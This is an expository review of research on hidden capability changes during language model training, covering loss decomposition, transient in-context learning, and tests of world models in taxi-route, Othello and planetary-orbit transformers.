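### Splitting the loss by direction

Predicting a token can require several skills, and its loss curve combines their effects. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) separate these effects with Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA). A network's parameters can be treated as one long list of numbers, which each training step moves in some direction. POLCA splits this movement into components and estimates how much each one changed the loss on each token.

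The calculation has three steps:

1. At regular intervals, the researchers find the directions in which the training loss curves most sharply, and add them to a set of mutually perpendicular directions.
2. For each token x and direction b, they estimate the change in loss between two checkpoints as (b · ∇L(x)) × (b · Δθ), plus a correction for curvature. The first factor is how steeply the token's loss changes in that direction, and the second is how far the parameters moved along it.
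3. They add up these changes over training, which gives a separate curve for every token in every direction, and then group tokens whose curves have similar shapes.

Suppose movement in one direction lowers a token's loss by 0.30 nats, while movement in another raises it by 0.25. The ordinary loss falls by 0.05 nats and looks almost flat, but POLCA shows both large changes.

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a three-layer transformer trained to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the answers' digits by their ordinary loss curves sorted them by position, because the model learned some positions sooner than others, but it did not isolate the digits that needed a carry from the previous column. At most 51% of the digits in any of these groups needed a carry, compared with 97% in one of POLCA's groups. About 36% of POLCA's groups had their sharpest change after the average loss had levelled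 off, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves did.

On a model trained on Wikipedia, POLCA found groups with recognizable grammar, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss on phrases that rename a noun moved opposite to the loss on similar phrases that don't, such as items in a list. Of the 26 directions kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. But POLCA finds only candidate skills, and a person has to inspect examples from each group to decide what they have in common.

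POLCA groups tokens by changes in their loss, so it cannot find a skill that a model never begins to learn. It would also tend to miss a skill that a model loses for good. Before grouping, the researchers discard tokens whose loss rises overall in the direction they are examining, which removed about half the tokens in each experiment. The method also takes a lot of computation. In the addition experiment, they measured the loss every 20 training steps, while most of Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. They have used it only on models with up to 40 million parameters.

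### Splitting a test by sentence type

Average scores on a behavioral probe can also hide changes. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) studied how Pythia models learn to match a verb to its subject, using ten training runs at each size from 14 to 410 million parameters. Their test uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the verb form. In some sentences, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "the athletes near the bike". They calculated accuracy separately for each combination of singular and plural nouns.

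For "is" and "are", they found that the models went through three stages. The models first preferred "is", the more frequent form, almost every time. Between about steps 128 and 512, they began to match the verb to the noun just before it. After that, accuracy rose on every type of sentence. The table shows calculated scores for three perfectly consistent strategies, not the models' measured accuracies.

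| Words before the verb | Always "is" | Match the nearest noun | Match the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| the athlete | right | right | right |
| the athletes | wrong | right | right |
| the athlete near the bike | right | right | right |
| the athlete near the bikes | right | wrong | right |
| the athletes near the bike | wrong | wrong | right |
| the athletes near the bikes | wrong | right | right |
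| Average accuracy | 50% | 67% | 100% |

When a model switches from the first strategy to the second, its average accuracy rises by 17 percentage points, but its accuracy on "the athlete near the bikes" drops from 100% to zero. Michaelov and Arnett observed a sharp drop on this type of sentence. For most other verbs the pattern was reversed, because the plural form, such as "admire", is more frequent. Results varied across individual verbs and training runs, and the study covers only English sentences of this kind.

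Unlike token curves and POLCA, this method can show that a skill is missing. A model that only ever learned to match the nearest noun would keep failing when the two nouns differed in number, however long it trained. But the method requires knowing in advance which sentences distinguish the rule from its shortcuts.

In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of testing to 91 small tasks, such as copying a word or turning "run" into "RUNNING". They followed nine models from four families and recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. The order was similar across models, with copying first and working out which person or thing a word refers to later. Tasks that combined several operations usually came after the operations they needed. Accuracy on most combinations that involved spelling a word backwards stayed at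 zero throughout the period they studied.

Liu and colleagues could also predict much of the learning curve for a combined task without testing the model on it during training. They compared the model's activations on that task with its activations on the other tasks, and assumed that similar tasks would develop in similar ways. But they used activations only from prompts that the model answered correctly, so they couldn't make this comparison for a task that the model never solves.

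Their checkpoints were roughly 20 billion tokens apart. Pythia 160M reached its lowest accuracy on the name task after about 4 billion tokens, so a similar dip would fall between two checkpoints even if one of the 91 tests could detect it.

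## In-context learning that fades as training continues

Pythia's models recovered from their early dip in name tracking, but in other experiments, models have acquired in-context learning and then gradually lost it while the loss kept falling. In-context learning means using examples in the prompt to do a task, without changing the model's parameters. Given "blick: 0, dax: 1, blick:", a model can answer 0 even if it never saw the word "blick" in training. The alternative is in-weights learning, where the model answers from associations stored in its parameters during training, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

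### A task with two solutions

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) designed a task that a model can solve in two ways. They took 1,600 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each, and gave every character a fixed numerical label. A prompt contained eight drawings with their labels, then a ninth drawing whose label the model had to predict. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth. Another three all showed one other character, so repeating the most common label wouldn't work. The model could find a matching drawing in the prompt and copy its label, or memorize the labels of all 1,600 characters.

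The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer for up to 50 million steps and used two main probes to see which strategy it relied on. The first randomly assigns the labels 0 and 1 to two characters in each prompt, so memorized labels don't help. It compares only the probabilities of 0 and 1, so guessing is right 50% of the time. The second keeps the training labels but includes no drawing that matches the last one, so the model has to answer from memory. Guessing on this probe is right 1 time in 1,600. The table simplifies the prompts to two characters, and the last drawing always shows character X, whose training label is 23.

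| Prompt | Labels shown | Answer by copying | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | X 23, Y 24 | 23 | 23 |
| Reassigned labels | X 0, Y 1 | 0 | 23 |
| No match | A 5, B 9 | none | 23 |
| Swapped labels | X 24, Y 23 | 24 | 23 |

Accuracy with reassigned labels rose and then fell, while accuracy without a match slowly increased. The training loss kept falling, and accuracy on training prompts reached 100%.

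In 2022, Stephanie Chan and others found that this kind of data strongly encourages in-context learning. They missed the later decline because they stopped training at 500,000 steps, 1% of the length of the 2023 run, before in-context accuracy had peaked. They did see the skill fade in some other runs, but some training prompts in those runs had no matching drawing, so the model needed to memorize labels anyway. The skill still faded in the 2023 experiment, where the model could solve every training prompt by copying.

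### Why the loss does not show the change

On training prompts, copying the label from the examples and recalling it from memory give the same answer, and the loss depends only on the probability of that answer. Suppose copying gives the right label a probability of 0.99 and memory later gives it 0.999. The loss falls from 0.010 to 0.001 nats, even though the model has stopped using the examples.

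Splitting the held-out loss into subsets doesn't help here. Researchers could isolate recall in ordinary text by finding tokens that required it. In this task, no prompt from the training distribution requires copying, so prompts that do require it have zero weight in the held-out loss. A test for copying has to include prompts from outside the training distribution.

Singh and colleagues plot the training loss, not a held-out loss. The two differ less than usual here because the drawings can form about 10²⁷ different prompts and the model was trained on at most 1.6 billion. Nearly every prompt was therefore new to the model, although the prompts reused the same 32,000 drawings.

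*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, by Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), provides a clearer test with new data. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol's probabilities depend only on the current symbol. Each chain had its own table of these probabilities for ten symbols. They drew fresh training sequences at every step from a fixed set of chains, and measured the error in the models' predicted probabilities on new sequences from both the training chains and unseen chains.

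With 128 training chains, the model's error dropped sharply at about step 600, both on new sequences from those chains and on new chains. After that, the error kept falling for the training chains but rose again for new ones. An ordinary held-out set comes from the same chains as the training data, so its loss would have kept improving while the model got worse at learning a new chain from the prompt.

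Park and colleagues explain the change by comparing two ways to predict the next symbol. The model can count what followed the current symbol earlier in the prompt. If symbol 3 has appeared 40 times and symbol 7 followed it 12 times, the estimated probability of another 7 is

(12 + 1) / (40 + 10) = 26%

The added 1 and 10 keep the probabilities of unseen moves above zero. Counting works equally well on any chain, but it is imprecise when examples are limited. Alternatively, the model can memorize the training chains, work out which one best fits the prompt and use that chain's probabilities. This is more accurate on the training chains and worse on new ones. The transformer first learned to count and later switched to retrieving memorized chains.

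The researchers could detect this switch without testing new chains. They described the model's predictions as a weighted mix of these two algorithms and two simpler versions that ignore the order of the symbols. They fitted the weights using only sequences from the training chains, and the mix predicted how the error on new chains would rise and fall. The model's individual predictions therefore contained evidence of the change that averaging had removed. However, researchers can use this method only if they know which algorithms the model might be using.

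### Effects of size, data and regularization

Singh and colleagues varied the model and the data to see what would preserve in-context learning. One method they tried was L2 regularization, which discourages large parameter values by adding to the training loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared parameters.

| Change | Peak in-context accuracy | Decline after the peak |
|---|---|---|
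| More layers | No consistent effect | Similar |
| Wider model | Higher | Slower |
| More drawings per character, from 10 to 20 | Higher | Faster |
| More characters | Higher | Slower |
| Some characters moderately more common | Much later | Slower |
| A few characters extremely common | Skill never appears | – |
| Moderate L2 regularization | Skill persists | None seen |

Adding characters may help because the model sees each one less often and has less chance to memorize its label. To separate this from the effect of having more data, the researchers compared two datasets with 256,000 drawings each. In-context learning peaked higher and faded more slowly with 12,800 characters drawn 20 times each than with 1,600 characters drawn 160 times each.

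In the tests of unequal frequencies, a character's frequency was proportional to 1/rankᵃ. The second most common character appears half as often as the most common one when a = 1, and a quarter as often when a = 2. At a = 2, a few characters make up so much of the data that the model memorizes them and never learns to copy.

Regularization was the most reliable remedy in the 2023 experiments, but it left the model with little or no ability to answer from memory. Stronger regularization made the in-context skill fade again. Regularization helped when the researchers applied it only to the image encoder or only to the layers between attention layers, where earlier work suggests that transformers store facts. It did not help when they applied it only to the attention layers. This supports their view that regularization works by making memorization harder.

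The benefit of width may not carry over to other tasks. In the Markov chain experiments, a model four times as wide needed 16 times as many training chains before it learned to count. Park and colleagues suggest that a larger model can memorize the chains more easily. They also gave all their models the same total computation, so the wider ones trained for fewer steps.

The choice of probe affects how early a developer can see the decline. In shorter runs with 12,800 characters, accuracy with reassigned labels had not visibly fallen, but accuracy with swapped labels had. Swapped labels are a stricter test because the memorized label is also an available answer, so the model has to choose between it and the label in the prompt.

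### Why the skill appears and then fades

A model could lose a working strategy if another one eventually gave a lower loss. In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) compare how the two strategies improve with data. If the model has seen an item N times and there are C possible labels, the best memory-based predictor has an average loss above the minimum of about

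((C − 1) / 2) × (ln N / N)

With ten labels, this is 0.21 nats after 100 examples and 0.004 after 10,000. A predictor that copies from the prompt works immediately, but irrelevant labels in the prompt limit its accuracy because attention never ignores them completely. Copying is therefore better for rare items, and predicting from memory becomes better as examples accumulate. Chan and colleagues do not settle why copying fades when both strategies could in theory do equally well, as in the character task.

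*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, by Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), examines how in-context learning fades in a two-layer transformer. The network learned 12,800 characters, with only two labeled drawings in each prompt. After in-context learning had faded, the network used memory to decide which of the labels in the prompt to copy. It scored 98.7% when the right label was in the prompt but next to the wrong drawing. Its accuracy on prompts without a match was still barely above chance, so it was not simply answering from memory.

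This strategy shares part of its mechanism with in-context learning. Early in training, the two layers do the same kind of lookup that retrieves "Vantongeren" after "Ilse". The first layer records which drawing came before each label, and the second finds the label that followed a match for the last drawing. Later, the first layer stops looking back at the drawings, and the second looks for the label that training associated with the last drawing.

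To confirm that the change was in the first layer, the researchers combined layers from different checkpoints. Once the skill had emerged, replacing the second layer with its final version barely changed the network's behavior. When they kept the first layer fixed at one checkpoint and took the rest of the network from later ones, the network's behavior stopped changing.

The two strategies compete for the first layer, but both use the second. On prompts that only in-context learning could solve, a new network learned very slowly. It learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer from a network that had finished the normal training. That layer might have kept traces of earlier in-context learning, so they also tried second layers from a network trained only on prompts that required memory. Layers saved after roughly 10 to 32 million prompts still helped, while earlier and later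 ones did not. In-context learning therefore seems to appear because it needs some of the same parts as the slower strategy that replaces it.

A small mathematical model of this competition suggested a remedy. In simplified form, its loss is

L = (A + μ) × B + αC

A is the remaining error of in-context learning, B is the remaining error of the memory-based strategy, and C measures how much both use the first layer. If μ is positive, even perfect in-context learning leaves some loss, so the model eventually shifts to memory. If μ is zero, either strategy can remove the loss, and the model ends up using the one it learns faster. In the character task, the model learns in-context learning faster but has to match two different drawings of the same character. When the researchers put the exact drawing from the question among the examples, matching became easier and in-context learning persisted.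 It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer model.

### Loss and complexity

A more general explanation is that training first finds simple solutions and later finds more complex ones with lower loss. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. Each prompt contained pairs (x, y), where x was a list of eight numbers and y was a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. The eight weights defined a task, and the training data used a fixed set of M tasks.

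A model can estimate the weights from the prompt with ridge regression, a standard method that works for any task. It can also memorize the M training tasks and average them, giving each task t a weight proportional to

exp(−Σ (y − t·x)² / 2σ²)

where the sum runs over the examples in the prompt and σ² is the variance of the noise. Tasks that fit the examples badly get almost no weight. For any finite M, this has a lower average loss on the training tasks than ridge regression, but it does worse on others.

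When trained on 16 to 128 tasks, the transformers first made predictions close to those of ridge regression, then shifted toward predictions based on the memorized tasks, so their error on new tasks fell and then rose. With 362 or more tasks, their predictions approached those of ridge regression and stayed close to them until training ended.

Carroll and colleagues explain this with a result from Bayesian statistics. After n samples, the preferred solution is approximately the one with the lower value of

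nL + λ ln n

where L is its loss and λ measures its complexity. Suppose memorizing lowers the loss by 0.01 but raises λ by 20. Ridge regression is preferable up to about 20,000 samples, and memorizing after that. With more training tasks, memorizing them takes a more complex solution and gives a smaller advantage. If the advantage shrinks to 0.001, the change comes at about 250,000 samples.

The researchers estimated λ for their trained transformers and found that the memorized solution became more complex as M rose. Its complexity passed that of ridge regression at around the number of tasks where the temporary phase began. But transformers learn by gradient descent, not Bayesian inference, so the formula is only an analogy. The formula also predicts that memorization should always replace ridge regression eventually, and it is unclear why networks with many tasks never left ridge regression.

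Turnbull and Simon (2026) show in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* that the same rise and fall can occur without competing circuits. They studied the same kind of task using kernel regression, which fits data with a fixed set of features. As the amount of data grows, kernel regression learns simple polynomial terms before more complex ones. The early terms are enough to approximate ridge regression, and the later ones pull the model's estimates toward the memorized tasks, which suggests that the general solution is an incomplete version of the memorized one.

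Their theory also correctly predicted a result in transformers. Memorization depends on statistics of the training tasks beyond their average and spread. When Turnbull and Simon removed some of those details without changing the number of tasks, transformers took much longer to memorize the tasks. This shows that in-context learning can fade without competition between circuits, but it doesn't rule out such competition in the character task, where exchanging layers gave direct evidence for it.

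### Evidence from language models

Singh and colleagues' 2023 study did not test large language models. Its closest experiment replaced the drawings with token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens at a model's input) from Meta's LLaMA models. In-context learning faded in that experiment whenever it appeared. The researchers suggest that it may last longer in language models because text contains many different words with very unequal frequencies.

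*Dual Process Learning*, by Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), found that a narrower skill, using context to handle a token the model has never seen, fades in real language models. They tested Pythia-1.4B at checkpoints throughout its training on arguments of the form "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are". An answer counted as correct if the model gave Z a higher probability than Y. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when all three were ordinary letters, but when X was an unfamiliar token, it rose early and then fell below chance.

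They found a similar decline in MultiBERTs, a set of models trained to fill in missing words. They used a simple classifier to tell nouns from adjectives based on the models' activations, in sentences like "The ___ is ___" with random embeddings in the blanks. Its accuracy rose early in training but fell to chance by the end. But trained embeddings also become less like random ones during training, so the test may partly measure how well a model handles unfamiliar inputs.

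In a small synthetic version of this task with very unequal word frequencies, the model reached near-perfect validation accuracy but failed on the rarest words. L2 regularization did not help, but resetting all the embeddings every 1,000 steps early in training did. The resets meant the model couldn't rely on memorized information about each word, so it learned to use the context, and it kept that skill after the resets stopped.

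Anand and colleagues adapted this method to GPT-2 Large by replacing about 10% of tokens with random embeddings during 2,000 steps of fine-tuning. Accuracy on arguments with an unseen token rose from 2% to 92.7%, while accuracy with ordinary letters fell only from 93.3% to 92.3%.

Memorization may also weaken in-context learning after pretraining. When Chan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a small Google language model, to memorize certain data, it became less able to learn from its prompt. None of these experiments shows that ordinary in-context learning, with familiar words, fades during the pretraining of a large language model.

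## Street maps and planetary orbits

In the character task, copying and memory gave the same answers until researchers changed the labels. City routes pose a similar problem, because a model can name a legal next turn without learning how the streets connect. The target capability here is a world model, an internal representation of the system that produced the data. For taxi routes this is a street map, and for planetary orbits it could be the law of gravity.

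### Legal turns in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, 2024) built three sets of routes on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Two sets connect the start and end points of real taxi rides, one by the shortest path and the other by the shortest path in simulated traffic. The third contains random walks, which take a random legal turn at every intersection. Each training sequence lists, in order, the start, the destination, the route as compass directions such as N or SW, and an end marker. The researchers trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the next token, and for each set they analyzed the model with the best held-out performance.

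Given the true route so far, the models' top-ranked next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time. When the models wrote whole routes between pairs of points that were not in the training data, 96–99% were valid. The model trained on shortest paths found the shortest route 97% of the time.

Legal turns are weak evidence of a map, though. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop disks until the board is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board, yet it predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions. If players choose columns at random, it also has the lowest possible loss, ln 7 or 1.95 nats per move, until a column fills up.

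### Two tests from automata theory

A street map can be treated as a deterministic finite automaton, a system with finitely many states in which the current state and the input determine the next state. In the taxi data, a state is the current intersection and the destination, and the inputs are turns. The Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that for any two different states, some sequence of turns is legal from one but not from the other. That sequence may be long, so a test of single turns can miss the difference.

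Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations. Their compression test uses two routes of equal length that have the same destination and have reached the same intersection. The model generates 30 continuations of one route. The pair passes if the model, given the other route, assigns every token in those continuations a probability above 1%.

The distinction test compares routes that end in two different states and looks for continuations that are legal from only one of them. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts after the route that allows them and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of the continuations the model accepts after only one route that are in fact legal after only that route.

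| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths in simulated traffic | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model told different states apart almost perfectly but failed the compression test half the time. When the researchers shortened the continuations to one turn, the same model scored 100% on compression.

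The compression test is strict. If each continuation has 60 tokens, a pair has to pass 1,800 checks, and a single failure fails the pair. At an error rate of one token in 2,600, half the pairs would fail. The score also depends on the threshold, and no threshold gave good scores on every measure. The random-walk model's compression score was 0.16 with a threshold of 10% and 0.99 with a threshold of one in a million. But the lower threshold also made the model accept many illegal turns, so its distinction recall fell to 0.11.

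For the other two models, a further problem is that the tests start from randomly generated routes, which wander in a way that shortest paths never do. Training on shortest paths also doesn't reward a model for giving much probability to a turn that is legal but leads away from the destination. Low scores could therefore partly reflect unfamiliar input and a mismatch between the turns the tests accept and those the training favors.

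### Impossible streets and forced detours

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. They generated 6,400 routes between random pairs of points and gave them to an algorithm that used real streets as long as a route was legal. When a route made an illegal turn, the algorithm added the new street that made the largest number of the following turns legal. The map for the random-walk model had streets labeled northwest that ran east, and streets that passed over other streets.

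A model with a good map might produce the same picture if it made occasional mistakes. To check, the researchers took a set of correct routes and mislabeled one random turn in some of them, matching the number of routes the model had got wrong. The resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

They then forced the models to take detours by replacing some of their turns with other legal ones. When they replaced one turn in ten at random, only 8% of the shortest-path model's routes were valid, compared with all of the random-walk model's. The random-walk model had trouble only under extreme conditions, with 51% of its routes valid when the researchers replaced three-quarters of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest. They concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

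Results on the board game Othello also depended on the training data. A model trained on randomly generated games scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures, and kept playing legally no matter how often the researchers replaced its moves. A model trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression and completed only 5% of games legally when they replaced one move in ten at random. Both models had done well on tests of single moves.

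### The map inside the random-walk model

These tests used only the models' outputs. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the activations of the same random-walk model and found an accurate map.

They first averaged the activations at each intersection over many rides. They then estimated the taxi's position during a new ride by finding the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. For 99.6% of intersections, this gave the right answer at least 90% of the time on held-out rides.

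A map needs streets as well as places, so the researchers also looked for streets in the model's activations. For each compass direction, they trained a linear formula to predict from the activations which intersection the taxi would reach if it turned that way. The formulas were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of training, including for turns the taxi did not take. When the researchers shuffled the answers, accuracy fell to 0.03%.

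Information in the activations may have no effect on what a model does. To test whether the model used its map, Beckmann and colleagues edited the taxi's position in the activations. Suppose the taxi is one turn west of its destination, so the correct move is east. They subtracted the pattern for that intersection and added the pattern for an intersection just south of the destination. If the model uses this pattern, it should now go north. In 200 such cases, the model chose the correct move for the new position 93% of the time. It chose that move 8% of the time when they used the patterns of random intersections, and never without the edit.

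They also found a pattern that encodes the direction from the taxi to its destination. When they removed it, at least 99.5% of turns were still legal, but the share of rides that reached a destination 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%. Making legal turns and reaching the destination therefore rely on partly separate mechanisms, and a test of legal turns would not detect the loss of this pattern.

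### How a model with a good map gets lost

The model has 1,600 numbers per token to store the taxi's position, but the patterns for 4,516 intersections mostly occupy only 244 dimensions, so they overlap. If the signal for the true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the model may choose a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. Beckmann and colleagues produced this error deliberately by adding the pattern of a wrong intersection to the activations. At the highest strength, the model's next move became illegal in 48% of cases, and each of these moves was legal at the added intersection.

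Most such mix-ups are harmless. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns, so the model usually confuses places where the same turns are possible. It also bases its position estimate partly on its estimates for earlier steps, which helps it recover.

The signal is weakest when the taxi has driven a long way and is still far from its destination. States with at least 60 moves taken and 20 to go make up 0.1% of the states in ordinary held-out rides. They make up 5.4% of the states in rides like those used to draw the map, where the start and destination were much farther apart, and 57.4% of the rides that left the streets did so in such states. Forced detours have a similar effect because they keep sending the taxi away from its destination.

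The researchers give the same explanation for the compression failures. In nearly every case, the model represented that both routes led to the same place, but it made mistakes later in the long continuations. In all 146 pairs of routes, including the 94 that failed, the activations at the end of both routes indicated the right intersection. The researchers then kept 60 pairs of routes fixed and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.98 for destinations up to four moves away and 0.17 for destinations more than 60 moves away.

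As a final check, they added the correct position to the activations after every move. The share of rides that left the streets fell from 8.5% to 2.7%, a drop of about two-thirds. Success with detours rose only from 63% to 72%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69, which closed about a quarter and a third of their gaps to a perfect score. The experiment therefore leaves much of the failure on the detour and compression tests unexplained. Localization errors could account for more of it than these figures suggest, because a single edit of fixed strength may not fully repair the position.

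### Which claims survive

Beckmann and colleagues took the same measurements on other taxi models. The last row shows a smaller model, trained with ordinary next-token prediction, from the study of next-latent prediction.

| Training routes | Intersections identified | Streets predicted | Intersections where position edits work | Long rides that stay on the streets | Success with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
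| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 14.9% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest paths in simulated traffic | 17.1% | 12.2% | 16.9% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, smaller model | 99.7% | 81.9% | 88.5% | 96.7% | 77.5% |

The 2024 claim largely holds for the two models trained on shortest paths. These measurements are better evidence for it than the compression and distinction scores, because the researchers read position from each model on held-out rides of the kind it was trained on. The models encode something about position. In a separate check, a trained classifier identified the shortest-path model's position 92% of the time, but editing the activations along the classifier's directions changed the next move as intended in only 20.5% of cases. The models also track compass direction, which may be most of what they need to write efficient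 routes.

Whether the random-walk model recovered the street map depends on what recovery means. Vafa and colleagues judge it by the model's outputs and require the model to accept exactly the routes that are legal on the true map. By that definition the model still fails, and it does handle extreme detours poorly. But the drawing with impossible streets does not show what the model has stored. Their check with mislabeled turns ruled out only randomly placed errors as the explanation, while the model's errors cluster in unfamiliar situations and are often turns that are legal somewhere else.

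*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) separates three levels of evidence: what a model does, what its activations encode, and whether the model uses that information. The 2024 study had evidence on the first two. A classifier could read position from the random-walk model's activations 99% of the time, but Vafa and colleagues gave more weight to the behavioral failures. Without experiments that changed the activations, they could not tell whether the model lacked a map or had one that it sometimes misread.

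Because the model already has a map and doesn't need to learn the streets, longer rides in the training data might be enough to fix the model, as Beckmann and colleagues suggest. Results for the smaller model in the table support this view. Its map is no more accurate than the larger model's, but it gets its position wrong a third as often and handles detours better. Its size is probably not the reason, since it also made six passes through the data instead of one.

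The compression score is a poor guide to how well a model handles detours. Teoh and colleagues compared four training methods on the random walks, and all four models scored 100% on legal next turns. Plain next-token training had a compression score of 0.65 and produced valid routes in 85% of tests with random detours. A variant of multi-token prediction scored only 0.32 on compression but did slightly better on detours, at 87%. Next-latent prediction was best or tied for best on both measures, with 0.71 and 95%. On the shortest-path data, *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports higher compression scores from multi-token prediction.

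Even a very bad model can do well on compression, because its continuations may be wrong in the same way after both routes. After 200 training steps, a model that Beckmann and colleagues trained themselves scored 0.40 on compression, although only 1.8% of its long rides stayed on the streets. The model learned which turns were legal long before it could reliably keep track of where it was. By step 10,000, its average activations at an intersection gave the exact set of legal turns 99.4% of the time, but 51.5% of long rides still left the streets. By step 300,000, only 5% did.

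### Testing how a model extrapolates

A model could track the state of its world during its usual task and still fail to use that state for anything else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this called an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some generalizations over others when several fit the data.

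One of their examples is a line with five positions, on which a marker starts at position 1 and can move left, move right or stay. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. The probe works as follows:

1. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. They fine-tune the model to predict the labels of 100 example sequences.
3. They record its predictions for other sequences.
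4. They repeat this with 100 sets of random labels, starting from the same pretrained model each time.

If the model generalizes by position, it should always make the same prediction for two sequences that end in the same place, and often make different predictions for sequences that end in different places. The researchers score each property separately, with 0 for an uninformative model and 1 for a perfect one. Both scores are necessary because a model that gave every sequence the same prediction would satisfy the first property without distinguishing any positions.

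On the five-position line, every pretrained model's top prediction was always a legal move. But the transformer scored 0.48 for treating equal positions alike and 0.68 for distinguishing different ones. An LSTM, an older network that carries a fixed-size memory from step to step, scored 0.78 and 0.92. All the models did well with two positions and got worse as positions were added.

The Othello results are harder to interpret. The table compares a pretrained transformer, whose top predictions were legal moves 99.9% of the time, with one that had no pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned both in the same way and also trained them to predict three other properties of the board.

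| Measure | No pretraining | Pretrained on Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Treats equal boards alike | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Distinguishes different boards | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy: which color has more pieces | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Accuracy: whether black has more pieces in the top or bottom half | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Accuracy: whether black has more pieces on the edges | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Pretraining left the transformer's probe score for treating equal boards alike almost unchanged and lowered its score for distinguishing different boards. Yet it improved the transformer's performance on all three tasks, and by a great deal on two of them, so a low probe score does not mean that a model has learned nothing about the state of the board. The researchers report that models with better probe scores still generally did better on these tasks, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.97.

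Vafa and colleagues also tested what the models had learned instead. When they fine-tuned models to reconstruct the whole Othello board, the boards often had errors but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. On the probe, the pretrained transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different ones. The other models showed the same pattern. Knowing which moves are legal lowers the loss on next-move prediction, so a model may first learn the board features that determine them.

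The taxi model also groups intersections by their legal turns, but it can still distinguish almost all of them. So a model can tend to generalize by legal moves and still have a detailed map.

### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

The same researchers applied their probe to planetary motion. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described each planet's orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between any two bodies, where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them:

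F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Kepler's ellipses predict where a planet will be. Newton's law of gravity also applies to problems the ellipses don't cover, such as the pull of one planet on another.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation explained by the predictions) above 0.9999. Its mean squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times lower than the error from assuming that the planet had not moved. The model would have passed any check based on held-out prediction error.

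They then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on a planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points along orbits in our own solar system. Its predictions at the remaining points were poor. In a larger version with thousands of solar systems, they used symbolic regression, a search for a simple formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe the force predictions. They ran it on five samples of systems and got five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they replaced the transformer with a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

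A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit around a much heavier sun, so the transformer could hardly infer that mass from the planet's positions. This might make the comparison seem unfair. The researchers reduced this problem by including two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data, which left only the distance to vary within a system. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, where both bodies' movements reveal their masses. The resulting formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was still wrong.

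The experiment is good evidence that the transformer did not have Newton's force in a form that fine-tuning could easily use. Vafa and colleagues go further and suggest that it had learned piecemeal rules that changed from one sample of data to another. But the changing formulas describe its force predictions after fine-tuning, and its original orbit predictions could come from a consistent method that doesn't use forces.

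### Ellipses and forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for such a method. They began with a possible flaw in the 2025 setup, which had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. At the start of training, the embeddings of neighboring bins are no more alike than those of distant bins. After training, a linear formula could recover the coordinates from the embeddings only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. The embeddings could still encode the positions in a more complicated form, as the model's accurate predictions suggest.

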